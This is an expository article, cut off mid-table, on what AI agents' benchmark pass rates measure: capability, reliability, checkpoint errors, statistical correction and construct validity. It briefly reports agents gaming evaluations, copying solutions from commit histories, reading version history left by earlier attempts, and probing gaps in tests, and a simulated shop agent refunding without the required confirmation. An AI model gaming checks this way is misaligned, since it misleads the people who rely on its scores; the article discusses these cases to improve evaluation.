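# Capability, reliability and evaluation quality in the pass rates of AI agents

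## What an agent's pass rate measures

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and changing database records. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a check. The pass rate is the share of attempts that pass these checks, and it is the figure on most leaderboards and in most announcements of new models. It depends on whether the agent can do the tasks, how often it succeeds at those it can do, and whether the checks accept correct work and reject incorrect work.

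The best-known pass rates come from programming. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 repair tasks from real software projects, and the best model tested, Claude 2, completed 1.96% of them. By February 2026, the top score was 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of those tasks screened by human reviewers, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). On a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Agents plainly became much better at programming over this period, but it is harder to say how much any single percentage reflects the agent rather than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the audit that reports the SWE-bench Pro figures, found that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

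### One task from issue to verdict

SymPy is a free Python library for algebra. A user reported that its `kernS` function, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. On GitHub, where SymPy's developers keep their code, such a report is called an issue. This issue became a SWE-bench task, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents it as an example of a good task.

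A task has an instruction, a starting environment and a success criterion. In the SymPy case, the instruction is the text of the issue, the environment is the SymPy code before the developers fixed it, and the criterion is a set of tests hidden from the agent.

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, or harness, to turn that text into actions. Scaffolds range from a bare loop to elaborate systems that produce several solutions and review them. SWE-bench has a separate leaderboard that runs every model in the same bare loop, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. According to *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), each reply from the model must contain exactly one shell command. The scaffold executes the command, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. If the model formats its reply wrongly or a command takes too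 long, the scaffold adds the error message to the conversation and continues the loop.

On the SymPy task, an agent might search the code for `kernS`, open the file that defines it, run the failing example to see the crash, change a few lines and run the example again. The run ends when the model issues a command whose output begins with an agreed completion marker, or when the scaffold stops it at a limit on cost or steps. One complete run is an attempt. The transcript is the full record of an attempt, including every message, command, output and any visible reasoning.

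Once the agent has finished, the grading software applies the agent's edit to the code and runs two groups of tests. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the SymPy developers' repair. For `kernS`, the relevant test line checks that the function returns `2*x/(x-1)` when given the input from the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the developers' repair, so a failure among them means that the agent's edit has broken something else. Jimenez and colleagues report a median of 51 of these additional tests per task. The attempt passes only if every test in both groups passes, and there is no partial credit.

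In one failed attempt from the original SWE-bench experiments, the tests correctly rejected a faulty repair. Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, formatted one kind of section wrongly when a particular setting was on. SWE-Llama, a model the SWE-bench team had trained for such repairs, edited the right function but made it behave as if the setting were always on. One of the tests exposed the error by running the function with the setting off.

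In this report, a checkpoint is the check that decides whether an attempt passes or fails, though engineers usually use the word for a saved copy of a model's weights. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "grader" for roughly this kind of check and "trial" for an attempt.

A checkpoint can be something other than a test suite. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop and an airline. Its checkpoint compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the single correct final state, and searches the agent's messages for facts the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund. For work with no single correct result, the checkpoint may be another language model with a scoring guide, or a person.

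An agent's pass rate is the share of its attempts at each task that are accepted, averaged over all tasks. It is called pass@1 when one attempt is counted per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) observe in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that most researchers run each task exactly once. They define an agent as a model paired with a scaffold, so a pass rate measures the pair and not the model alone. On a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, GPT-4's pass rate was 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a later one.

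### What a single verdict can mean

A pass on the SymPy task depends on the agent's capability, its reliability and the quality of the evaluation, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent can repair the bug. Capability is whether the agent can do the task at all within its budget and setup. Reliability is the share of attempts that succeed on tasks within the agent's capability. Evaluation quality is how closely the checkpoint's verdicts follow the behaviour that the task's author intended.

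Running an agent on the same task many times shows the difference between its capability and its reliability. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presents three short programming problems for which a single sample from its model, Codex, had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 probability of passing the tests. Codex could solve all three, but a single try at each would most likely have produced one pass and two fails. Those fails would not have shown whether Codex could solve a problem one time in six, one time in two hundred, or never.

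The same 2021 paper established pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, as the standard way to count repeated attempts in code generation. Chen and colleagues took the metric from earlier work by Kulal and others and gave it a better estimator. In 2024, Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the probability that all k attempts pass, because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time.

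When researchers run each task only once, as most do on SWE-bench, a pass doesn't show how reliably the agent can complete the task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a recorded pass that the original checkpoint confirmed on regrading. Five new attempts at the same task then produced three passes and two failures.

A checkpoint can accept incorrect work, which is a false pass, or reject correct work, which is a false fail. In the simulated shop of *τ-bench*, an agent may issue a refund without first asking the customer to confirm, which the shop's policy forbids. The attempt still passes because the database ends up in the correct state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success. Anthropic gives an example of a false fail from a later version of the same benchmark. While booking a flight, its model Claude Opus 4.5 found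 a loophole in the airline's policy and arrived at what Anthropic considers a better solution for the customer. The attempt failed because the written criterion did not allow for that solution, though it is debatable whether the airline would have wanted the loophole exploited.

There are, then, several routes to either verdict. The illustrations below are invented, and use the SymPy task.

| Verdict | What happened | How it could look on the SymPy task |
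|---|---|---|
| Pass | Correct work | The edit removes the cause of the crash |
| Pass | A lucky attempt | The edit is right, but this agent finds it once in ten attempts |
| Pass | Weak tests | The edit handles the one expression in the test and still crashes on similar ones |
| Pass | A remembered answer | The model reproduces the developers' published repair from its training data |
| Fail | The agent cannot do it | No attempt within the budget finds the fault |
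| Fail | A slip on this attempt | An agent that usually succeeds mistypes a variable name |
| Fail | Tests that reject valid work | The crash is gone, but a test demands a function name that the issue never mentions |
| Fail | A crashed environment | A missing package stops the tests from running |

In this table, a lucky attempt is a success that the same agent would seldom repeat. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term differently. It classes 10.7% of 1,136 passing attempts on SWE-bench Verified as "Lucky Passes", meaning that the agent reached a working edit through a disorderly process, such as retrying blindly, undoing its own progress or never verifying the result. That term describes how the agent worked, and an agent that works this way could still pass every time.

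Remembered answers are hard to classify because the edit itself may be good. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its visible reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. The code was correct, but the pass does not show that the agent could handle a comparable bug in a project it had never seen. A competent programmer working only from the issue would probably have failed the test, so the pass depended on two defects, a remembered answer and a test that required an unstated detail. Agents can also look answers up. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had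 already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

Environments cause failures more often than one might expect. In 2024 OpenAI listed unreliable setup among the main problems of the original SWE-bench, because tests could fail regardless of what the agent had written. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on the 484 of the 500 tasks that Epoch AI has validated on its own infrastructure. A faulty environment can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

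### Who needs which part of the number

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) attributes much of the confusion over benchmarks to people with different purposes treating the same score as if it served them all. A team building an agent mainly wants to know whether its last change broke anything, while a customer choosing between products wants a ranking. Neither purpose requires the score to measure an underlying ability, but other decisions depend on what contributes to the score.

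A developer deciding what to fix needs to know why attempts fail, and the same pass rate can have different causes. If the agent cannot do a class of task, it may need a stronger model, more training or better tools. If it can do the task but sometimes makes mistakes, adding a step in which it checks its own work might be enough. If the tests reject valid edits, the agent doesn't need to change, and training it to satisfy those tests will probably make it worse. Anthropic advises reading the transcripts, which can show whether a failed attempt contains a real mistake or a valid solution that the tests rejected. Its guide also separates tasks that measure whether an agent can do something at all from tasks that measure whether it still does so reliably. A low pass rate on the first kind is useful because it leaves room to improve, while a rate much below 100% on the second kind is a warning.

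For a company considering deployment, reliability and the pattern of failures matter most. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that an average cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. If an agent fails on every request involving two currencies but no others, the company can send those requests to its staff. If it fails on one request in ten with no pattern, the company has to pay someone to check all ten. According to the paper, an agent with 90% success and no pattern to its failures may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its output but unacceptable as a system that acts on its own. The company should also worry more about false passes than false fails, because a false pass hides errors that customers will later find, like the refund that nobody confirmed,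 while a false fail makes the agent look worse than it is and may cost a sale.

Safety teams use pass rates to judge whether a model has a dangerous ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that a later version completed it in 6 of 10. A success rate of 3 in 10 would be dismal for a commercial product, but one complete success is largely enough to establish that a model has the dangerous ability, because an attacker can try again. Reliability still matters, since a failed attempt against a real network might alert the defenders.

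False fails are the more serious error here, because they make a dangerous model look safe. OpenAI gave this as a reason for screening SWE-bench, which it used to track how well models could act autonomously. Broken tasks were hiding part of what the models could do. A poor scaffold can also hide ability. GPT-4's scores differed tenfold between scaffolds, so a model that fails with one may succeed once somebody writes a better one. OpenAI concluded that developers should repeat such evaluations as often as needed, including during and after training. False passes can also mislead a safety team. If it mistakes remembered answers or weakly tested edits for real ability, it will overestimate the model and may spend its effort guarding against the wrong thing.

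## Why one number cannot be split into three

A short equation shows how capability, reliability and evaluation quality combine in a pass rate. For task number i in a benchmark, let pᵢ be the chance that an attempt is truly correct. Let sᵢ be the chance that the checkpoint accepts a correct attempt, and fᵢ the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. An attempt passes if it is correct and accepted, or incorrect and accepted anyway, so the chance of a pass, qᵢ, is

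qᵢ = sᵢpᵢ + fᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Suppose an agent repairs the SymPy bug correctly in 80% of its attempts, and the tests accept 90% of correct repairs and 25% of incorrect ones. Then 72% of attempts are correct and pass, 5% are incorrect and pass, and the pass rate is 77%. This is close to the true 80% only because the two kinds of test error partly cancel. In medicine, s is called the sensitivity of a diagnostic test and 1 − f its specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same equation for language models that grade other models' answers.

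For a whole benchmark, let C be the share of tasks that the agent can do and R its average success rate on those tasks. On the remaining tasks it never succeeds, so the average chance of a correct attempt is C × R. If s and f are the same for every task, the pass rate of the benchmark is

Q = sCR + f(1 − CR)

This is one equation with four unknowns. C and R appear only as a product, so even with exact values of s and f, we could work out CR but not C or R separately. If s and f are unknown, we cannot work out CR either. For example, a pass rate of 60% fits both an agent that does everything correctly under tests that reject 40% of correct work and an agent that does nothing correctly under tests that accept 60% of incorrect work.

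The second possibility is realistic. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. Some of the simulated customers ask for things the airline does not allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that does nothing passes those tasks. The paper also reports that an agent could score 100% on another benchmark, SWE-Lancer, without completing any tasks.

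### Four agents that score 60%

The four invented agents below have the same pass rate for different reasons.

| Agent | C | R | s | f | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| The erratic agent | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| The underrated agent | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 60% |
| The overrated agent | C × R = 0.5 | | 1 | 0.2 | 60% |

The specialist solves 60% of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest, because it lacks an ability they require. Retrying those tasks wastes money, since the tenth attempt will fail like the first.

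Retrying works well for the erratic agent, which can do every task but succeeds on only six attempts in ten. If the attempts are independent and somebody can recognise a correct one, three attempts will include at least one success 94% of the time.

The underrated agent needs no changes. All its work is correct but the tests reject 40% of it, so the benchmark's maintainers have to repair the tests. Its score will then rise from 60% to 100%.

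The overrated agent is correct on half its attempts but scores 60%, because the tests accept one wrong attempt in five. Stricter tests would lower its score to 50%. Its developer would still have to find out whether it is a specialist that can do half the tasks or an erratic agent that can do all of them half the time, since the two need different fixes.

### What repeated runs can identify

Running each task many times gives a separate estimate of qᵢ for each task instead of the single number Q. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, runs each task 20 times. It models the attempts as independent, with a fixed chance of success θ, so the chance of k passes in a row is θᵏ. In an example from El Filali and Bedar, an agent that rebooks a flight successfully 70% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 34.3%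 chance of three successes. They treat the first figure, pass@3, as a measure of capability and the second, pass^3, as a measure of reliability.

This works well with a perfect checkpoint. Over 20 attempts per task, the specialist would pass 20 times on 60% of the tasks and never on the others, while the erratic agent would pass about 12 times on each. But θ is the chance of passing, which is q in the notation above, not p. The underrated agent can produce either pattern, depending on how its tests go wrong. If they randomly reject 40% of correct work, its results will look like the erratic agent's. If they are sound on 60% of the tasks and reject everything on the rest, its results will look exactly like the specialist's. The counts don't show in either case that all its work was correct.

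The same confusion affects pass@k and pass^k. If an agent never does a task correctly, but a lax judge randomly accepts one in five of its wrong attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten attempts passes, so pass@10 would suggest an ability the agent doesn't have. A flawless agent whose tests randomly reject 40% of correct work has only an 8% chance of passing five times in a row, so pass^5 would make it look very unreliable.

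Results of 0% and 100% are the hardest to interpret. If every attempt at a task fails, the agent may be unable to do it, the instructions may make it impossible, or the checkpoint may reject correct answers. If every attempt passes, the agent may have mastered the task, or the checkpoint may accept almost anything. More attempts make the estimate of q more precise but do not distinguish between these explanations. An intermediate result, such as 12 passes in 20, is slightly more informative because it shows that either the attempts differ in a way that affects the verdict or the checkpoint is inconsistent.

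*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on using coding agents to revive old software, describes a case of misleading failures. Three models calculated foreign-currency figures that matched one another to the last bit but contradicted the reference answer. Running the models another hundred times would presumably have produced more failures. Agreement among different models was a better clue to the faulty reference than the number of failures, though it wasn't proof, because models can share a mistake. Reading the specification settled the matter, because it had never defined a scale factor that the reference used.

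### Correcting the pass rate for errors in the checkpoint

If people check a sample of attempts by hand, they can estimate s and f, and then solve the equation for p:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

q = f + (s − f)p

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

For the overrated agent, this gives (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5, the true share of correct attempts. This share is again the product CR, so estimating C and R separately also requires repeated runs.

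The formula comes from epidemiology. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they warn that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate study had compared a rapid test in common use there with a laboratory standard. The rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections, so s is 0.941, and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people, so f is 0.031. The corrected prevalence is (0.053 − 0.031) / (0.941 − 0.031), or about 2.4%, less than half the raw figure. But its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty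 comes from f, which was estimated from only 32 people.

The equation also shows whether a raw score is too high or too low. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw scores are too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it. A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 because the judge's errors multiply every difference by s − f, here 0.6. At exactly 75%, the score is correct even though 15% of the individual verdicts are wrong. Even perfect work would score only 90% with this judge, so a benchmark may appear to have room for better answers when only the grading can be improved.

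Even with a good checkpoint, the size of the correction depends on the score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers made the same criticism. Its judge had an s of 87.1% and an f of 3.2%. At these rates, the formula leaves a raw share of 20% almost unchanged, raises 80% to about 92%, and lowers 5% to about 2%, which removes more than half of the score. Pass rates on very hard benchmarks are therefore suspect, because a few false passes can make up most of a low score.

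The correction becomes less reliable as s and f get closer, and it fails when they are equal. The checkpoint then accepts correct and incorrect work equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the formula divides by zero. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states the condition that rules this out. Even when s and f differ, the formula divides any error in the pass rate q by s − f. A one-point error in q becomes an error of 1.1 points in the corrected figure when s − f is 0.9, and ten points when it is 0.1. Errors in the estimates of s and f also grow as s − f shrinks. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with their fairly good judge and a raw score of 30%, narrowing the confidence interval to less than ten points takes about 200 hand-checked answers, half of them correct and half incorrect.

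Edwards and colleagues explain that a corrected value below 0 or above 1 means no true rate could have produced the observed result with the assumed s and f. For example, tests that accept only half of all correct work and no incorrect work cannot produce a 60% pass rate. Either the estimates of s and f came from too few cases or they came from a setting that doesn't resemble the benchmark.

A second failure, harder to notice, occurs when the formula uses error rates that don't apply to the agent being scored, since a judge's error rates can differ between agents. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for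 Qwen. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates for each model moved the estimated difference to almost zero, but its interval, from −63.5 to +52.8 points, was too wide to be useful. With a second judge, the shared correction also gave the wrong direction, by a smaller margin.

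These were answers to exam questions, but the same algebra applies to agents' work. There are good reasons to expect that s and f depend on the agent as well as the tests. Tests will accept more of an agent's correct work if it writes repairs in the developers' own style than if it solves the same bug in an unusual way. They will also accept more of its incorrect work if it looks for gaps in the tests than if its mistakes are unintentional.

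Error rates also vary between tasks. *VerifierBench* (2026) had language models write checkpoints for agent tasks, then tested the checkpoints on work known to be correct or incorrect. In the nine configurations examined for this pattern, 87.9% to 96% of wrongful rejections came from checkpoints that rejected everything submitted for their task, so s was zero for those tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit by Rajan of SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, a training collection, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong edit.

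Averages can therefore mislead. If 20 of 100 tasks have tests that reject everything and the other 80 have perfect tests, the average s is 0.8. One agent solves 60 of the 80 tasks with perfect tests and none of the others. Another solves the same 60 and also the 20 with broken tests. Both score 60%, and the formula corrects both to 75%, but the true figures are 60% and 80%. The correction would be right for each agent if s were the share of that agent's correct attempts that the tests accept, which is 1 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Measuring this share requires hand-checking a fresh sample of every agent's work, and the formula was attractive largely because it seemed to make that unnecessary.

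Using error rates measured on another kind of checkpoint is even riskier. *Veritas* (2026) tested AI-written checkpoints on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Checkpoints from most of the AI systems rejected more than half of the reference solutions, partly because some never produced a verdict. The benchmark's official tests mostly made the opposite error, accepting incorrect work.

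### What counts as "can" and "correct"

C and R appear in the equation as facts about the agent, but the line between them is partly a convention. In the Codex paper, single samples had a 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 chance of passing on three programming problems. Assuming the tests were sound, how many of these problems Codex counts as able to do depends on the success rate required.

| Lowest success rate that counts as "can" | C | R | C × R |
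|---|---|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 100% | 36% | 36% |
| 10% | 67% | 54% | 36% |
| 50% | 33% | 90% | 30% |

Codex counts as capable of everything but unreliable under the loosest rule, and as capable of little but reliable under the strictest, even though its behaviour is the same in every row. The product CR hardly changes until the rule is strict enough to exclude the problem that Codex solves one time in six.

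The number of attempts is a similar convention. Ten attempts at the hardest of the three problems have a 5% chance of producing a success, and a thousand attempts have a 99% chance. An evaluator who stops at ten will probably record that the model cannot solve the problem. Limits on cost, time and steps also matter, because an agent that the scaffold stops after 50 commands cannot finish a job that takes it 60. A claim that an agent can or cannot do something therefore needs to specify the budget, the number of attempts and the lowest success rate that counts as being able to do it.

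Researchers' terms reflect this ambiguity. El Filali and Bedar use pass^k to measure reliability, while Bjarnason and colleagues call it both a measure of consistency and a pessimistic bound on capability. Both descriptions make sense, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once, while a company needs the agent to succeed every time. Distinguishing unreliability from inability is still useful because they have different remedies, but there is probably no natural boundary between them.

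Some failures could be attributed to either the agent or the evaluation. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts system errors, including errors in the connection to the model, as unsuccessful attempts. That is sensible for a company that will depend on the same connection, because its customers will experience those failures too. A researcher who wants to know what the model can do would instead attribute them to the evaluation and rerun the attempts.

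"Correct" must also be defined before p, s or f can have a value. In the earlier example, the agent issues a refund without asking the customer to confirm. That attempt is correct if the task's purpose is to leave the database in the right state, and the checkpoint should accept it. If the purpose is instead to follow the shop's policy, the attempt is incorrect and accepting it is a false pass. Changing the purpose can therefore move an attempt from the first term of the equation to the second without changing the pass rate.

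For this reason, Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) ask benchmark designers to settle the intended use before they choose abilities to measure, tasks or scoring rules. Under their framework, *ECBD*, which borrows from educational testing, designers should say which systems will take the test, who will use the results and how those users should interpret them. Otherwise, the researchers warn, designers may choose what is convenient or customary, and users may apply the benchmark to something it was never meant for.

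### Construct validity

Even if a checkpoint never errs, the task may not measure the ability that people care about. Zhu and colleagues distinguish outcome validity, which means that a pass indicates success at the task, from task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability in question. s and f describe outcome validity. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports a task that lacked task validity. It was supposed to show whether agents could write a numerical solver, a program that approximates the solution of equations step by step. The task never required a solver, so its scores were not evidence of that skill, even for the three strongest models, which did write real solvers of up to 1,560 lines.

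Psychologists worked on this problem long before AI agents existed. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to specify what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests can be checked against an obvious standard, such as later job performance, but a test of an attribute like anxiety has no such standard. The committee introduced the term construct validity for these cases, and Cronbach and Meehl (1955) worked out the concept in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. A construct is an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. To validate the test, they derive predictions from the theory of the construct and check whether the scores match them.

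Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Its scores also correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of how tense a person is and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. This pattern favours the anxiety interpretation, and no single correlation could have shown that. Cronbach and Meehl use the term "nomological network" for the web of predicted relations that gives a construct its meaning.

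A claim about C alone needs little of this analysis, because C only counts the tasks on a particular list that an agent can do. The analysis becomes necessary when somebody concludes that an agent is good at programming, can reason, or could work unsupervised.

Repeating a test doesn't help to show what it measures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, define reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods as different as possible. They cite experiments from the 1930s that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals with an activity wheel and with a box containing an obstruction. Repeated measurements on the wheel correlated at 0.83 for hunger and 0.92 for thirst. But hunger and thirst on the wheel also correlated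 with each other at 0.87, while hunger on the wheel correlated with hunger in the box at only 0.48. The wheel's very consistent results apparently reflected something about how the animals behaved in wheels.

Campbell and Fiske conclude that every test combines a trait and a method, and that its scores reflect both. An agent benchmark's scores similarly reflect both the ability it is supposed to measure and the agent's skill with the required tools, formats and type of instruction. If two benchmarks use the same format, agents may rank the same way on both because some handle the format better. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% required a specific output format, which can be difficult for a model in its own right. Repeated runs would reproduce that difficulty. Graders can likewise agree perfectly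 about a distorted signal, as Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity*, which proposes that losses of validity multiply across three layers of an evaluation.

The psychologist Samuel Messick later named the two ways irrelevant features can lower or raise a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), a test has construct-irrelevant difficulty if it requires something outside the ability being measured, as when a history exam is so wordy that poor readers fail it. It has construct-irrelevant easiness if some people can succeed without the ability, for instance because they already know the passage in a reading test. In agent benchmarks, a hidden test that requires an unstated function name adds irrelevant difficulty, and a published repair in the training data adds irrelevant easiness. Messick also holds that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted,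 not of the test itself. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether SWE-bench is valid in general. It may be a valid measure of progress at repairing well-known Python projects but a poor measure of the ability to maintain a company's private code.

Researchers disagree about what a valid interpretation requires. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, argue that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. They want researchers to study the processes that produce the scores rather than correlations with other attributes. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, objects that this standard is too demanding for language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to contain an attribute such as reasoning.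 Research on models' internal mechanisms has mostly explained narrow behaviours. Freiesleben therefore returns to Cronbach and Meehl's network, which needs only a theory of how abilities relate, and adds that it is much easier to give many tests to one model than to one person. However, the best-developed networks describe human abilities. A person who can solve hard equations can usually follow simple instructions, but researchers can't assume that this is true of a model.

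Borsboom and colleagues' demand for a causal explanation seems partly achievable for a pass rate, even if questions about inner attributes remain open. An evaluator can remove a suspected shortcut and see whether the score falls, or read what the agent did to pass. Benchmark designers have often offered much less. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed presented any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More correlations would help only up to a point, because, as Cronbach and Meehl observe, when two tests of the same construct disagree, we cannot tell from the disagreement alone whether the first test, the second test or the idea of the construct is at fault.

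## Repeated runs of the same task

Repeating a task gives an estimate of how likely the agent is to pass it. Researchers usually summarise the results with pass@k (at least one pass in k attempts) and pass^k (passes in all k attempts). Both measures are simple but easy to miscalculate.

### Estimating pass@k and pass^k

Suppose an agent makes m attempts at a task and passes c of them. To estimate what would happen in k attempts, we can imagine drawing k of the m recorded attempts at random. Let choose(m, k) be the number of different groups of k that we could draw. Of these groups, choose(c, k) contain only passes and choose(m − c, k) contain only fails, so the estimates for this task are

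pass^k = choose(c, k) / choose(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − choose(m − c, k) / choose(m, k)

Ten attempts at a task form 45 pairs. If 3 attempts pass, 3 of the pairs contain two passes and 21 contain two fails, so pass^2 is 3/45, or 7%, and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. For each metric, the benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

The pass@k formula comes from Chen and colleagues, who drew 200 samples per programming problem to estimate pass@k for values of k up to 100. Drawing only k samples and checking whether any passed would have given a result that varies much more from one evaluation to the next. Yao and colleagues gave the matching formula for pass^k.

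Both formulas are unbiased, meaning they give the right answer on average over many evaluations. A common shortcut for pass^k, raising the observed pass rate c/m to the power k, is biased. Suppose an agent passes a task half the time, so its true pass^2 is 25%, and an evaluator makes two attempts. The shortcut gives 100% if both attempts pass (a quarter of the time), 25% if one passes (half the time), and zero if neither does. These estimates average 37.5%. The unbiased formula gives 100% when both attempts pass and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 25%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@2 averages 62.5% when the true value is 75%. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show the same bias in pass@k.

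The bias can change published figures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* uses the shortcut on each task to calculate pass^20 from 20 attempts. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 attempts on 44 of the 507 tasks, or 8.7%, but the paper gives its pass^20 as 11.75%. The paper's figure is higher because a task passed 19 times out of 20 still counts as 36% of a task passed every time.

Averaging the pass rate over tasks and then raising the average to the power k causes a much larger error. The two invented agents below both pass 50% of their attempts on 100 tasks.

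| Agent | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes each of the 100 tasks half the time | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| Always passes 50 tasks and never passes the other 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising 50% to the fifth power gives 3%, which is right for the first agent but 47 points too low for the second. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) explains that a benchmark's pass@k is the average of a separate curve for each task, so the average pass rate doesn't determine it. The table shows the two extremes. For any average pass rate, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent and highest when the agent always passes some tasks and never passes the rest.

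Anthropic's guide to agent evaluation uses the shortcut when it says that an agent with a 75% success rate has a 42% chance of passing three times in a row. That is correct for one task with a known success rate, but for a benchmark with an average of 75%, pass^3 could be anything from 42% to 75%. The guide also says that by ten attempts pass@k approaches 100% and pass^k falls to 0%, but for the second agent in the table both would stay at 50% however many attempts it made.

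Evaluators can also miscount attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes software that applied the pass@k formula to the tests within one submission, as if each test were a separate attempt. A submission that passed 4 of its 10 tests got a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passed 2 of 5 got 100%, although both submissions were incorrect and each agent had made only one attempt.

### Sixty thousand attempts on SWE-bench Verified

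Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much an agent's score varies when the same evaluation is repeated. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview, which is Qwen3-32B with further training as a coding agent, and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train the model. They tested each combination at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (word fragment). They ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

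In each configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The table shows five of the configurations.

| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Mean pass rate | Worst run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
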